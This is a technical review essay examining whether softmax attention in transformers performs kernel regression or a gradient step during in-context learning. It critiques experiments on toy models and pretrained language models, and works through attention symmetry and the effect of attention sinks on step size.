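Measuring attention weights directly can show whether a deeper model also uses a kernel. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) measure them for data on a manifold, a curved surface inside a higher-dimensional space. They first prove that a five-layer transformer can compute a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimate exactly. The early layers calculate the squared distance from the query to each context point, and the last layer applies softmax. They use this construction to bound the prediction error of the best-fitting transformer. With enough training tasks, how fast the bound falls with context length depends on the dimension of the surface, not that of the surrounding space.

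The experiment used five-layer transformers trained on smooth random functions on an ordinary sphere, with softmax attention only in the last layer. It compared the last layer's attention scores with the kernel exp(−‖x−x_i‖²) on 5,000 test contexts for each context length.

| Context length | Average correlation | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
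| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Correlations this high over thousands of contexts can't be due to chance, so the last layer does attend more to nearby points. The evidence that the kernel is Gaussian is much weaker, because many functions that fall with distance would correlate well with a Gaussian, and Shen and colleagues did not compare any others. Their histograms also leave out negative correlations, which occurred in about 8% of contexts of length 4 and 8 and about 5% of those of length 16. The table probably leaves them out too, because the standard deviation it reports at length 4, 0.21, is too small for an average that includes them.

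The decline with context length is compatible with the kernel account. Shen and colleagues always used the same reference kernel, with β = 2, but by the bandwidth argument β should rise as the context gets longer. For points spread evenly over the sphere, an exact Gaussian kernel with β = 15 has a correlation of about 0.67 with the reference kernel. The result at length 32 could therefore come from an exact Gaussian kernel of a different width or from a kernel of another shape. Fitting the width for each trained model would help distinguish these two explanations.

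The trained models also can't implement the proven construction exactly, because they had only one attention head per layer. The construction needs up to one head for each combination of context point and input coordinate, or 96 heads for 32 points in three dimensions.

Shen and colleagues also ran five sentences through GPT-2 and sorted the scores of one last-layer head from highest to lowest. They describe the resulting curves as having some kernel shape, but any scores sorted this way would form a declining curve.

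### When the kernel matters

The spread of the scores roughly indicates whether the kernel description adds anything. The effective number of examples in the average, 1/Σ_i p_i², is also useful. It equals n for uniform weights and 1 for a nearest-neighbour rule. The table gives approximate values for long contexts and typical queries. The classification row uses the width measured in three dimensions, σ² = 0.091, and treats the context points as evenly spread.

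| Layer | Standard deviation of scores | Effective share of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two opposite heads, linear regression | 0.28 | 92% |
| Best single head, linear regression | 1.0 | 37% |
| Single head, classification on a sphere | 6.3 | 9% |

The opposite heads barely depend on the exponential kernel. He and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with other functions that are roughly 1 + Cs for small scores s, including 1 + tanh(s) and (1 + Cs)², and kept the division by the sum. The trained layers again formed opposite pairs, with learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01, and had nearly the same errors as a linear gradient step. One can still describe the softmax version as a difference between two kernel averages, but a linear step predicts its behaviour just as well.

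The exact shape of the kernel matters just as little at the nearest-neighbour end, because any weights that fall steeply enough with distance select the same label. The kernel description is most informative between these extremes, when a prediction draws on several neighbours but not on most of the context, as it does in the classification head.

The best single head on linear regression has a moderate spread of scores, 1, yet its average prediction is still linear. The exponential kernel affects how much the prediction varies between contexts, but not the kind of function the head computes. The kernel shows up in the average prediction only if the target functions curve or the inputs are not normally distributed.

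## Can a gradient step be told apart from a weighted average?

A kernel gradient step that starts from the zero function and uses a context-adaptive learning rate has the same formula as a weighted average of the labels times a constant, so no experiment on the predictions of a single softmax layer can tell the two apart. They differ when the starting prediction is not zero or when the layer runs more than once, but experiments on these cases have mostly used linear attention.

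### What a match establishes

Gradient descent is attractive as an account of learning because its updates depend on the model's errors. But when the starting function is zero everywhere, each error in the first step is just the label, so correcting the errors means adding up the labels.

The softmax layers that Dragutinović and colleagues trained closely matched the idealised step. Many other rules would have failed this test, including linear attention and a kernel of the wrong width. But a softmax head with two free parameters has the same formula as the idealised step, so the match shows that training found matrices of the constructed form, and calling the result a gradient step adds no prediction. Dragutinović and colleagues also use the weighted-average description when they say that selection copies the labels of similar examples and that the adaptive rate has "some of the flavor of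 non-parametric algorithms".

A kernel step with a fixed learning rate is easier to tell apart from a weighted average. If every label rises by 10, a weighted average also rises by 10, but the kernel step generally does not. Softmax attention with η₀ = 1 does rise by 10, so by this test it is an average, and it can be described as a gradient step only if each query can have a different learning rate.

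### Many losses give the same first step

The loss can't be identified from the first step either, and this is true of more losses than squared loss and cross-entropy. For a context point x_i with label 1, where the current function predicts f, the table shows the multiple of k(x_i, ·) that one step with η = 1 adds.

| Loss | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, ½(f − 1)² | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
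| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−f)) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Exponential, exp(−f) | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − f) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear, −f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For label −1, replace f by −f and reverse the signs. At f = 0 the losses differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the weight matrices on cross-entropy, but that doesn't show which loss, if any, the layer reduces during a forward pass.

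The linear loss is the odd one out. It has no minimum, and its step is the same however good the current prediction is.

### A dual model for any weights

In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu use this linear loss to describe softmax attention as gradient descent without assuming special weights or tokens that join an input to its label. They take a softmax layer as it is and define a second model, the dual model,

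f(z) = Wφ(z)

where φ is the feature map of the exponential kernel. Each context token t_i supplies one training example, with input W_K t_i and label W_V t_i. The loss is

−(1/ηD) Σ_i (W_V t_i)·f(W_K t_i)

where D is the softmax denominator. For a query token t, the test input is W_Q t. After one gradient step with learning rate η from starting weights W₀, the dual model predicts

W₀φ(W_Q t) + (1/D) Σ_i (W_V t_i) exp(W_K t_i · W_Q t)

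The second term is softmax attention over the context. If the query token also attends to itself, its contribution goes into the starting weights, W₀ = (1/D)(W_V t)φ(W_K t)ᵀ. The prediction then equals the layer's output exactly, for any choice of the matrices.

Ren and Liu call D a constant, but it depends on the query, though not on W. A new query therefore changes the loss and, with self-attention, the starting weights too, so each query needs its own dual model. This complicates the extension to several layers, because the next layer also needs outputs for the context tokens. To get them from the dual model trained for the query, Ren and Liu subtract its starting prediction and rescale the remainder by D/D_i, where D_i is the denominator for context token i.

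They checked the equivalence on a trained layer with 15 context tokens, using 1,200 random features in place of the exact kernel. After 15 epochs of training, the dual model's prediction matched the layer's output. This confirms the algebra, but a layer with random matrices would have passed the same check. The match also depends on when training stops. Because the loss is linear, training for twice as long would double the change in W, whereas a method that corrects errors would be converging.

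### Can a universal description be evidence?

Every softmax layer has a dual model, including layers that learn nothing from the context. If W_V is zero, for example, the dual model trains on labels of zero and learns nothing. Because a dual model exists in every case, its existence is not evidence about what a particular trained layer has learned.

The dual model's training examples can be evidence of a gradient step. In the kernel construction, they are the real inputs with their real labels, while in a random layer they are arbitrary mixtures of inputs and labels. To tell which a layer has, one has to examine W_K and W_V, as Dragutinović and colleagues did. The dual model is then a way to organise the findings.

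Empirical comparisons without a baseline can also fail to show whether a model is doing gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports that untrained models, which can't learn in context, score about as high on similarity to gradient descent as trained ones. *Learning without training* (2025) rewrites the effect of the context as a change of weights, which in a simplified linear setting is one gradient step. The paper presents this result more modestly, as an existence proof of what a model has the capacity to do.

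Ren and Liu defend their dual model mainly as a useful tool for analysis. In 2022, Dai and colleagues compared attention with gradient descent, but they used linear attention and left the loss and the training data vague. The dual model specifies both for softmax attention. Ren and Liu also use it to prove a generalization bound, in which the excess loss shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of context tokens. However, this loss measures how well the dual model's outputs align with the value vectors, not how accurately the layer predicts the query's label.

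They also use the dual model to suggest changes to attention, by analogy with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two versions of the same item. Here the two versions are a token's key and value. The results on linear regression were mixed:

- Since the linear loss has no minimum, they added a penalty on large W, which amounts to reducing the query token's own contribution. The penalty made the final result worse. Reversing its sign sped up training.
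- Passing the keys through a small network sped up training slightly, and a larger network also improved the final result.
- Subtracting some of the least-attended tokens from the values gave slightly faster training with the right settings.

A description can be a good source of ideas without being evidence for a mechanism. These experiments are weak evidence that the gradient descent description is even a good source of ideas, because the first idea worked only when reversed and the second added parameters, which often helps anyway.

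### A non-zero start and a fitted point

To separate the readings, give the layer a starting function f₀ that is not zero. A gradient step for squared loss should then add up the errors y_i − f₀(x_i), while an average of labels has no use for f₀. A constant f₀ won't do. If f₀ is c everywhere and the softmax weights are p_i, then

c + Σ_i p_i(y_i − c) = Σ_i p_i y_i

because the weights sum to one. With η₀ = 1, averaging the errors and averaging the labels give the same prediction.

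So let f₀(x) be the first coordinate of x, again on the circle with σ² = 0.5. The context has a point at 0° with label 2, where f₀ predicts 1, and a point at 180° with label −1, which f₀ predicts correctly. At the query, 20°, f₀ predicts 0.94. We then add a point at 60° with label 0.5, which f₀ also predicts correctly.

| Rule | Without the point at 60° | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel step from f₀, η = 0.138 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
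| f₀ plus softmax average of errors | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Softmax average of labels | 1.93 | 1.35 |

Adding a point that f₀ already fits does not change the fixed-rate step's prediction. An average of labels moves towards that point's label, 0.5. The middle rule, a gradient step with an adaptive rate, moves back towards f₀'s own prediction of 0.94, because the new point has no error but still enlarges the softmax denominator. Both the average and the adaptive step can therefore change when a fitted point is added, and telling them apart requires checking which value the prediction moves towards.

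The outcome also depends on the loss. Under squared loss, a correctly predicted point has no effect on the sum of errors. Under cross-entropy, a point's predicted probability stays below 1, so its influence should shrink gradually as the starting prediction improves, without reaching zero. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) look for this kind of pattern in language models by testing whether a surprising example has more effect than an expected one.

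The sphere task can't provide the test because its classes change with every context, so no starting prediction is better than treating them all alike. Dragutinović and colleagues give this as their reason for starting from zero. In a suitable task, all contexts would have something in common. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer transformer can take gradient steps from any starting point, so capacity is not the obstacle, at least with several layers.

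### Running the layer again

Even when both start from zero, gradient descent and weighted averaging behave differently when repeated. Each round of averaging replaces every context label with a weighted average of all the labels. For example, labels of 1, 0 and −1 at 0°, 60° and 180° become 0.71, 0.22 and −0.92 after one round, and all three approach 0.08 with further rounds. In repeated gradient descent, the context tokens instead hold the remaining errors, which approach zero.

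A layer trained to run only once may fail this test because its first run changes the context labels in the wrong direction. The layers on the sphere task mostly learned a positive output multiplier, and attention adds its output to the input, so the first run would add a multiple of the neighbours' average label to each context label. Descent requires subtracting the prediction. Failure on the second run would be weak evidence about the first, because training never used the outputs at the context tokens.

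A fair test has to train the layer for repeated use. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that if each layer takes one gradient step, the natural model to study is a transformer whose layers all share the same weights. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) studies such a model on linear regression and gives the standard result that the number of steps plain gradient descent needs grows in proportion to the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ. This result could serve as a test, because a layer that performs plain descent should need more repetitions when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Failing the test would not rule out every gradient method, since the looped linear-attention model that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain descent by also transforming its inputs.

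### The initialisation study

Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, tested a non-zero start with linear attention. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, and the full paper appeared in a journal the same month. Each context contains ten noiseless examples of a linear function w·x in ten dimensions. The weights w vary around a mean w₀ that all contexts share, so a good learner should start from w₀·x. The benchmark is one gradient step from there:

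w₀·x + η Σ_i (y_i − w₀·x_i)(x_i·x)

Xie and colleagues treat the zero in the query token's label slot as an initial guess, which the attention layer then adjusts.

With the guess fixed at zero, the trained layer matched the benchmark only when w₀ was zero. Otherwise its loss was higher, by an amount proportional to ‖w₀‖². Adding heads reduced the loss substantially up to 11 heads, one more than the number of dimensions, and hardly at all after that. Even with 11 heads, the layer did not reach the benchmark, and a twelfth provably can't lower the best achievable loss.

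A short calculation explains this pattern. A single head that takes the best step from zero has an excess loss of (11/21)‖w₀‖², or about 0.52‖w₀‖². More heads can partly make up for starting at zero instead of w₀. The average squared input, Σ_i‖x_i‖²/100, is close to 1 in every context, so multiplying it by w₀·x approximates the starting prediction. This takes ten heads, one for each coordinate, and an eleventh computes the step. Because the average isn't exactly 1, an excess loss of about 0.02‖w₀‖² remains.

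Xie and colleagues also state a theorem that, with infinitely many examples, the training loss has no stationary point unless w₀ is zero. This can't be right as stated, because in that limit one step from zero, with a learning rate of 1 on the averaged loss, predicts w·x exactly. The training loss is then zero, its minimum, so a stationary point exists for any w₀. The starting point matters mainly in short contexts. For the single head above, the excess falls from 0.52‖w₀‖² with ten examples to 0.01‖w₀‖² with a thousand.

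They then made the guess a linear function of the query and trained its weights together with the attention matrices. A single head matched the benchmark's loss, and its predictions and their derivatives with respect to the query were also close to the benchmark's. This is better evidence for a gradient step than any match from a zero start. A layer that added uncorrected labels to the same guess, at the same learning rate, would have had an excess loss of about 0.48‖w₀‖². The trained head must therefore have subtracted something close to w₀·x_i from each label, as a gradient step requires.

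The correction is relative to a function that training stored in the weights, so the head did not detect an error during the forward pass and then revise its answer. Xie and colleagues also put initial guesses in the prompts of two pretrained language models and found lower errors, but a reasonable guess gives almost any method useful information.

Their regression experiments do not include softmax attention, and nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on it. In such a test, the shared function would have to vary with x, because a softmax head with η₀ = 1 can reproduce a gradient step from a constant function by averaging the labels.

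## Do pretrained language models behave this way?

There is no good evidence that a pretrained language model learns from examples in its prompt by taking kernel gradient steps. The best-known experiments test a different claim, that examples in the prompt affect a model in the same way as fine-tuning it on them, and they support even that claim only weakly. Measurements of trained attention heads, which are more relevant, show that the scores are not exactly kernels on the model's token vectors. They also show that many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, which could in principle bring softmax attention closer to a step with a fixed learning rate.

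### From labelled points to text

In the prompt "Japan: yen. India: rupee. Poland:", inputs and labels occupy separate tokens, and a longer input can span hundreds of tokens. Earlier layers therefore have to gather each example's input and label into one token position before a head can carry out the kernel construction.

This prompt also shows a limit of the kernel step. A head that adds up the labels in the context can promote "yen" or "rupee", and the sum of their vectors might at most point towards currencies in general. The correct answer, "złoty", has to come from in-weights learning, and the examples only indicate which question to answer. The kernel step is therefore a candidate explanation mainly for tasks whose labels all appear in the prompt, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

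Many language models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. In the original version, the fastest-turning pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per token. Even with W_Q = W_K, two tokens with identical content three positions apart get a negative contribution from that pair, because cos 3 is −0.99. Slower pairs hardly turn over three positions, so the effect on the whole score is smaller.

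A language model also has many heads, 144 in GPT-2 Small, and a feedforward network after each attention layer. Any of these can transform the inputs before a head compares them.

The largest difference between toy models and pretrained language models may be how they are trained. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that researchers train toy models on lists of examples from the same family of tasks as the test. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. A proof or experiment showing that training on example lists produces the gradient step is therefore little evidence that training on text does too.

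Some of their other objections are less convincing. They calculate that von Oswald and colleagues' construction, at the size of LLaMa-7B, would make more than 99.99% of the entries of W_Q and W_K zero, whereas the real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. But the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the token vectors, and adjusting the matrices to match, gives the same attention scores with almost no zeros. They also object that the construction needs a learning rate divided by the number of examples, which a fixed matrix can't supply, but softmax attention does this division automatically.

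### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the original claim about real language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and split the remaining sum into a part from the query text and a part from the examples. The part from the examples has the form ΔW·q, where q is the query vector, so they interpreted it as a weight update and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

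To test this, they used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 labelled examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. Fine-tuning updated only the key and value matrices, with one step per example, in the order the examples had appeared in the first condition's prompt.

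Both methods improved accuracy. On the film-review dataset SST-2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while the prompt raised it to 92.7%. Over the six datasets, the prompt was ahead by 11 percentage points on average. Part of this gap may be because Dai and colleagues chose the set of examples that worked best in the prompt.

They reported three kinds of similarity:

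- Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- The changes to the attention layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes.
- Attention to the query text under in-context learning was more similar to the fine-tuned model's (0.44 and 0.43) than to the original model's (0.34 and 0.36).

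The first result needs a better baseline. On SST-2, the smaller model's prompt corrected 92% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, but the model got 93% of all answers right with that prompt, so we would expect about that much overlap even without a shared mechanism. The evidence is stronger on SST-5, a five-class version of the task, where the overlap was 67% and the accuracy only 45%.

Random changes are a weak baseline for the second result because they usually make a model worse, while fine-tuning and prompting both improve it. Two changes that help on the same task could easily resemble each other more than either resembles a random change, even if they work by different mechanisms. Dai and colleagues also list properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share, including the same examples, the same order and a direct effect only on keys and values. These similarities aren't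 findings, because Dai and colleagues built them into the fine-tuning baseline.

### Different behaviour in LLaMa-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi repeated the comparison with fewer restrictions. They gave LLaMa-7B one to eight examples from four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the whole model in one version and only the value matrix of a single layer in others, because von Oswald and colleagues' construction puts the implicit model there. They trained for 200 epochs at four learning rates.

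They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed. All three measures showed a clear gap between in-context learning and every kind of fine-tuning they tested. When prompts contained the same examples in different orders, the model's predictions agreed with each other much better than with those of a fine-tuned model.

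One of Shen and colleagues' own checks weakens this result. When they compared fine-tuned models from different learning rates and epochs, most pairs also had low overlap. Two models can therefore have low overlap even when both were trained by gradient descent, so low overlap with in-context learning can't rule out a common mechanism. Fine-tuning for two hundred epochs on at most eight examples is also very different from the single step that the theory describes.

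The amount of data needed is more informative. With eight examples, whole-model fine-tuning was barely useful:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (textual inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (textual inference) | 36% | 65% |

Fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to match what the prompt achieved with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the task from the prompt and then applies what it already knows, as the currency example would require. Any token outside the set of labels counts as an error, so accuracy on a two-class task can fall below 50%.

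Their other argument is that in-context learning is more sensitive to the order of the examples than fine-tuning is. A gradient step on a batch sums over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues put eight AGNews examples into ten different orders and found that the output probabilities of in-context learning varied significantly more than those of fine-tuning, even with optimizers that process examples one at a time. This is good evidence against a single gradient step that ignores order. It doesn't exclude all gradient methods, because causal attention makes repeated kernel steps depend on order too, and positional information can change the weights directly.

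### Faulty measures and missing baselines

Deutch and colleagues went back to Dai and colleagues' own tests and found a flaw in one of the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose that original output is z, and that two unrelated random changes, r and r', are each √3 times as long as z and at right angles to it and to each other. The new outputs z + r and z + r' are twice as long as z. After rescaling, the two differences are proportional to r − z and r' − z, whose cosine similarity is

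‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ · 2‖z‖) = 1/4

Two unrelated changes can therefore score 0.25, higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also revised the attention measure to compare changes in the attention scores. The original compared the scores themselves, which are similar in any case because both methods start from the same model.

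Untrained models scored about as high as trained ones overall, but the results varied by measure. For attention outputs, the trained model and one with random weights both averaged 0.09 over five datasets. For changes in attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the random one 0.15, and the trained model was clearly ahead on only some of the datasets. That advantage of 0.07 might reflect something learned, but it is far from showing an equivalence with gradient descent.

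Deutch and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the direction of information flow. During in-context learning, a layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on the layers above, because the gradient passes back through them. They tried a variant in which each layer predicts the next token itself and is updated using the resulting error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. They still consider these values low and say the improvement could have irrelevant causes.

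These experiments compare prompting with gradient descent on the language model's own weights. The kernel gradient step instead changes a small implicit function that maps inputs to labels, so none of the experiments tests it directly. A head could compute the kernel step exactly without its output resembling that of a fine-tuned model. The negative results count against Dai and colleagues' claim, but they leave the narrower claim that individual heads compute this step mostly untested.

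### A context rewritten as a weight change

A more recent approach starts from an identity that holds exactly, even with softmax. *Learning without training* considers an attention layer followed by a feedforward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query token without the examples, and a + δ the output with them. The context then has the same effect as removing the examples and adding

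ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). For example, if W is the identity, a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, in the lower left corner. Multiplying (2, 0) by the new matrix gives (2, 1), as required. Of all the weight changes that would do this, ΔW is the smallest.

The identity holds without training or softmax, and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer. Adding the context tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which the paper writes as gradient descent. A revised version acknowledges that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent on suitable linear losses. The dual model of softmax attention has the same problem.

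The paper's experiments are more informative than the identity, but they use small transformers trained on linear regression. Fine-tuning the feedforward weights on the same examples reduced the test loss in a similar way, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions. These results support a link with gradient descent in models trained on example lists, but there was already good evidence for that link.

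Another experiment tested whether a single weight change could reproduce the context's effect for every query. Ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model, whereas ΔW depends on the query through a and δ. The experiment used a one-layer regression model and fitted a fixed change to as many as 100 queries at a time. As the number of queries grew, the fixed change came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries. The same test on a language model would show how closely the prompted model behaves like a model with one fixed weight update.

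### Are the attention scores symmetric?

A kernel gives the same similarity in both directions, but a trained head may not. The head's score for a query token t and a context token t' is tᵀAt', where A = W_QᵀW_K. A is the sum of a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (A − Aᵀ)/2.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared the sizes of the two parts in dozens of pretrained models. Their score is meant to range from −1 for an antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a symmetric one, with about 0 for a large random matrix. The printed formula has an extra factor of 2 that doesn't fit this range, so the absolute values are a little uncertain. The table gives the median score over layers.

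| Model | Training | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fill in missing tokens | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | Fill in missing tokens | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | Fill in missing tokens | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Predict the next token | 0.12 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Predict the next token | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. A model that fills in gaps uses each token to predict tokens before and after it, which pushes A towards symmetry. A model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones.

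They also trained gap-filling models that started with W_K = W_Q, so the initial attention weights, before normalization, were an exact exponential kernel of the projected tokens. This start sped up training in most cases. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training, which moved the models away from an exact kernel, but they still ended up more symmetric than matrices with an ordinary random start.

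The scores of zero may be misleading because Saponati and colleagues score one matrix per layer instead of one per head, and LLaMA3 and Mistral-7B share each key matrix among several query heads. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) measured the symmetry of 9,512 heads in fourteen models that predict the next token, including Mistral-Small-24B, which also shares keys. In every model, between 76% and 99% of the heads were more symmetric than the random average.

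As shown earlier, even a symmetric matrix can't give an exact kernel if it has negative eigenvalues and a vector and its opposite are both possible inputs. In each of the 9,512 heads, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part were negative. O'Desky proves that this follows from having separate query and key matrices, provided that W_Qt and W_Kt can take any pair of values as t varies. Random matrices of the usual sizes satisfy this condition.

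But the number of negative eigenvalues doesn't measure how far a head is from a kernel. For example, if tokens are two-dimensional and a head has W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (1, 0.1), the symmetric part has eigenvalues of about 1.0025 and −0.0025. Half of them are negative, yet the head behaves almost exactly like a kernel.

Trained heads are not close to a kernel in this sense. O'Desky pairs the positive eigenvalues with the negative ones in order of size, and defines a score that is 0 if there are no negative eigenvalues and 1 if the two sets match exactly. The median score was between 0.77 and 0.87 in every model. By O'Desky's formula, a score of 0.77 means the smaller set has at least 72% of the overall size of the larger. Positive eigenvalues clearly dominated in 57% of heads and negative ones in 14%, while the other 29% were nearly balanced.

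These results still don't rule out a kernel comparison inside the head. Suppose each token vector has two parts, [a, b], where a describes the token itself and b describes the previous token, copied there by an earlier layer. An induction head compares a from the current token with b from each earlier token. Its score is the dot product a·b', and exp(a·b') is an exponential kernel between the two descriptions. But the matrix A that computes this dot product has a symmetry score of 0 and an eigenvalue pairing score of 1, both about as far from a kernel's values as possible.

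One would expect this arrangement when inputs and labels occupy separate tokens. W_Q and W_K need to produce comparable vectors from the tokens the head actually receives. Testing this requires measurements on real prompts, because it can't be inferred from the symmetry of the weights.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token of the text receives a large share of the attention, whatever that token is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering this attention sink and puts the share at 20% to 50% in some cases. The first token is a convenient place for a head to put spare weight because it is always available.

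*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that even without a special marker at the start of the text, the model turns whatever token comes first into a sink within two transformer blocks. The strength of the sink varies between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) finds a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

A sink can absorb attention weight without changing the output much if its value vector is small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured this in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. The researchers added an extra token to serve as a sink. In the middle layers, it took a large share of the attention but had a much smaller value vector than the other tokens. The models still improved when the researchers fixed its value vector at zero, so the sink can be useful without carrying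 information.

Some sinks are less passive. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of work on models that process images and text, cites one analysis that describes the sink as a way for a head to do nothing and a newer one that finds global information in it.

### What a sink does to the step size

A sink also enlarges the softmax denominator, which affects the learning rate in the gradient descent account. The following is a derivation from the formulas for softmax attention, not a published measurement. Suppose a head carries out the kernel construction on the labelled examples, and also attends to a sink with score s and a value of zero. The sink adds nothing to the numerator but adds exp(s) to the denominator, so the prediction is

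η₀ Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x) / (exp(s) + Σ_j k(x_j, x))

Setting s = 0 gives the modified softmax that Miller proposed. If exp(s) is much larger than the sum of similarities, the denominator is almost constant, and the head takes a kernel gradient step with a nearly fixed learning rate of η₀exp(−s).

The sink's share of the attention shows how good this approximation is. If that share is p(x), the prediction equals

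η₀ exp(−s) p(x) Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x)

so for a fixed s the learning rate is proportional to p(x). If the share stays between 80% and 90%, the rate varies by at most 12.5%. If it ranges from 20% to 50%, the rate varies by a factor of up to 2.5, which is hardly a fixed step. Some studies count a head as having a sink when the first token gets at least 30% of its attention, a threshold that *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) uses. Such a head could still be doing mostly ordinary averaging.

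The table shows the change for the three points on the circle, with η₀ = 1 and the same kernel width as before, σ² = 0.5.

| exp(s) | Sink's share at 20° and 240° | Predictions at 20° and 240° | Ratio of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sink) | 0%, 0% | 0.56, −0.73 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 47%, 76% | 0.30, −0.18 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 90%, 97% | 0.057, −0.023 | 1.08 |

Without a sink, the prediction at 240° is larger in absolute value than the one at 20°. A strong sink reverses this order, which matches the kernel gradient step. It also shrinks the predictions, so W_O W_V has to be larger to produce a step of useful size.

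This could fail in a real model because the score s is the dot product of the sink's key with the query vector, so it can change from one query to the next. If s increases by 1, the fixed rate η₀exp(−s) falls by a factor of 2.7, even if the sink has nearly all the attention before and after. A long context also weakens the sink. Repeating each of the three points ten times reduces the sink's shares in the last row from 90% and 97% to 47% and 76%.

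If sinks exist so that heads can do nothing when no token is relevant, then the sink dominates when the head contributes least. When several tokens match the query well, their weights grow, the sink's share falls, and the head goes back to averaging. The fixed-rate approximation may therefore be most accurate when the head has little effect on the output, unless the head's output multiplier is large.

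If the sink's value v isn't zero, the head adds p(x)v to its prediction. When the sink takes most of the attention, this term is nearly constant, and a later layer could subtract it. But the head still adds up the labels themselves rather than their differences from v, so the term isn't the starting function of a gradient step.

Some models have such a term built in. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, each head has a learned number in its softmax denominator that belongs to no token and has no value vector. This number is the same for every query, which removes the problem of a changing s. These models are also convenient for testing the derivation, because one could read the number from the weights and calculate how much the learning rate varies over real prompts. A nearly constant rate would not show that the head's values represent labels or that its scores compare the corresponding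 inputs.
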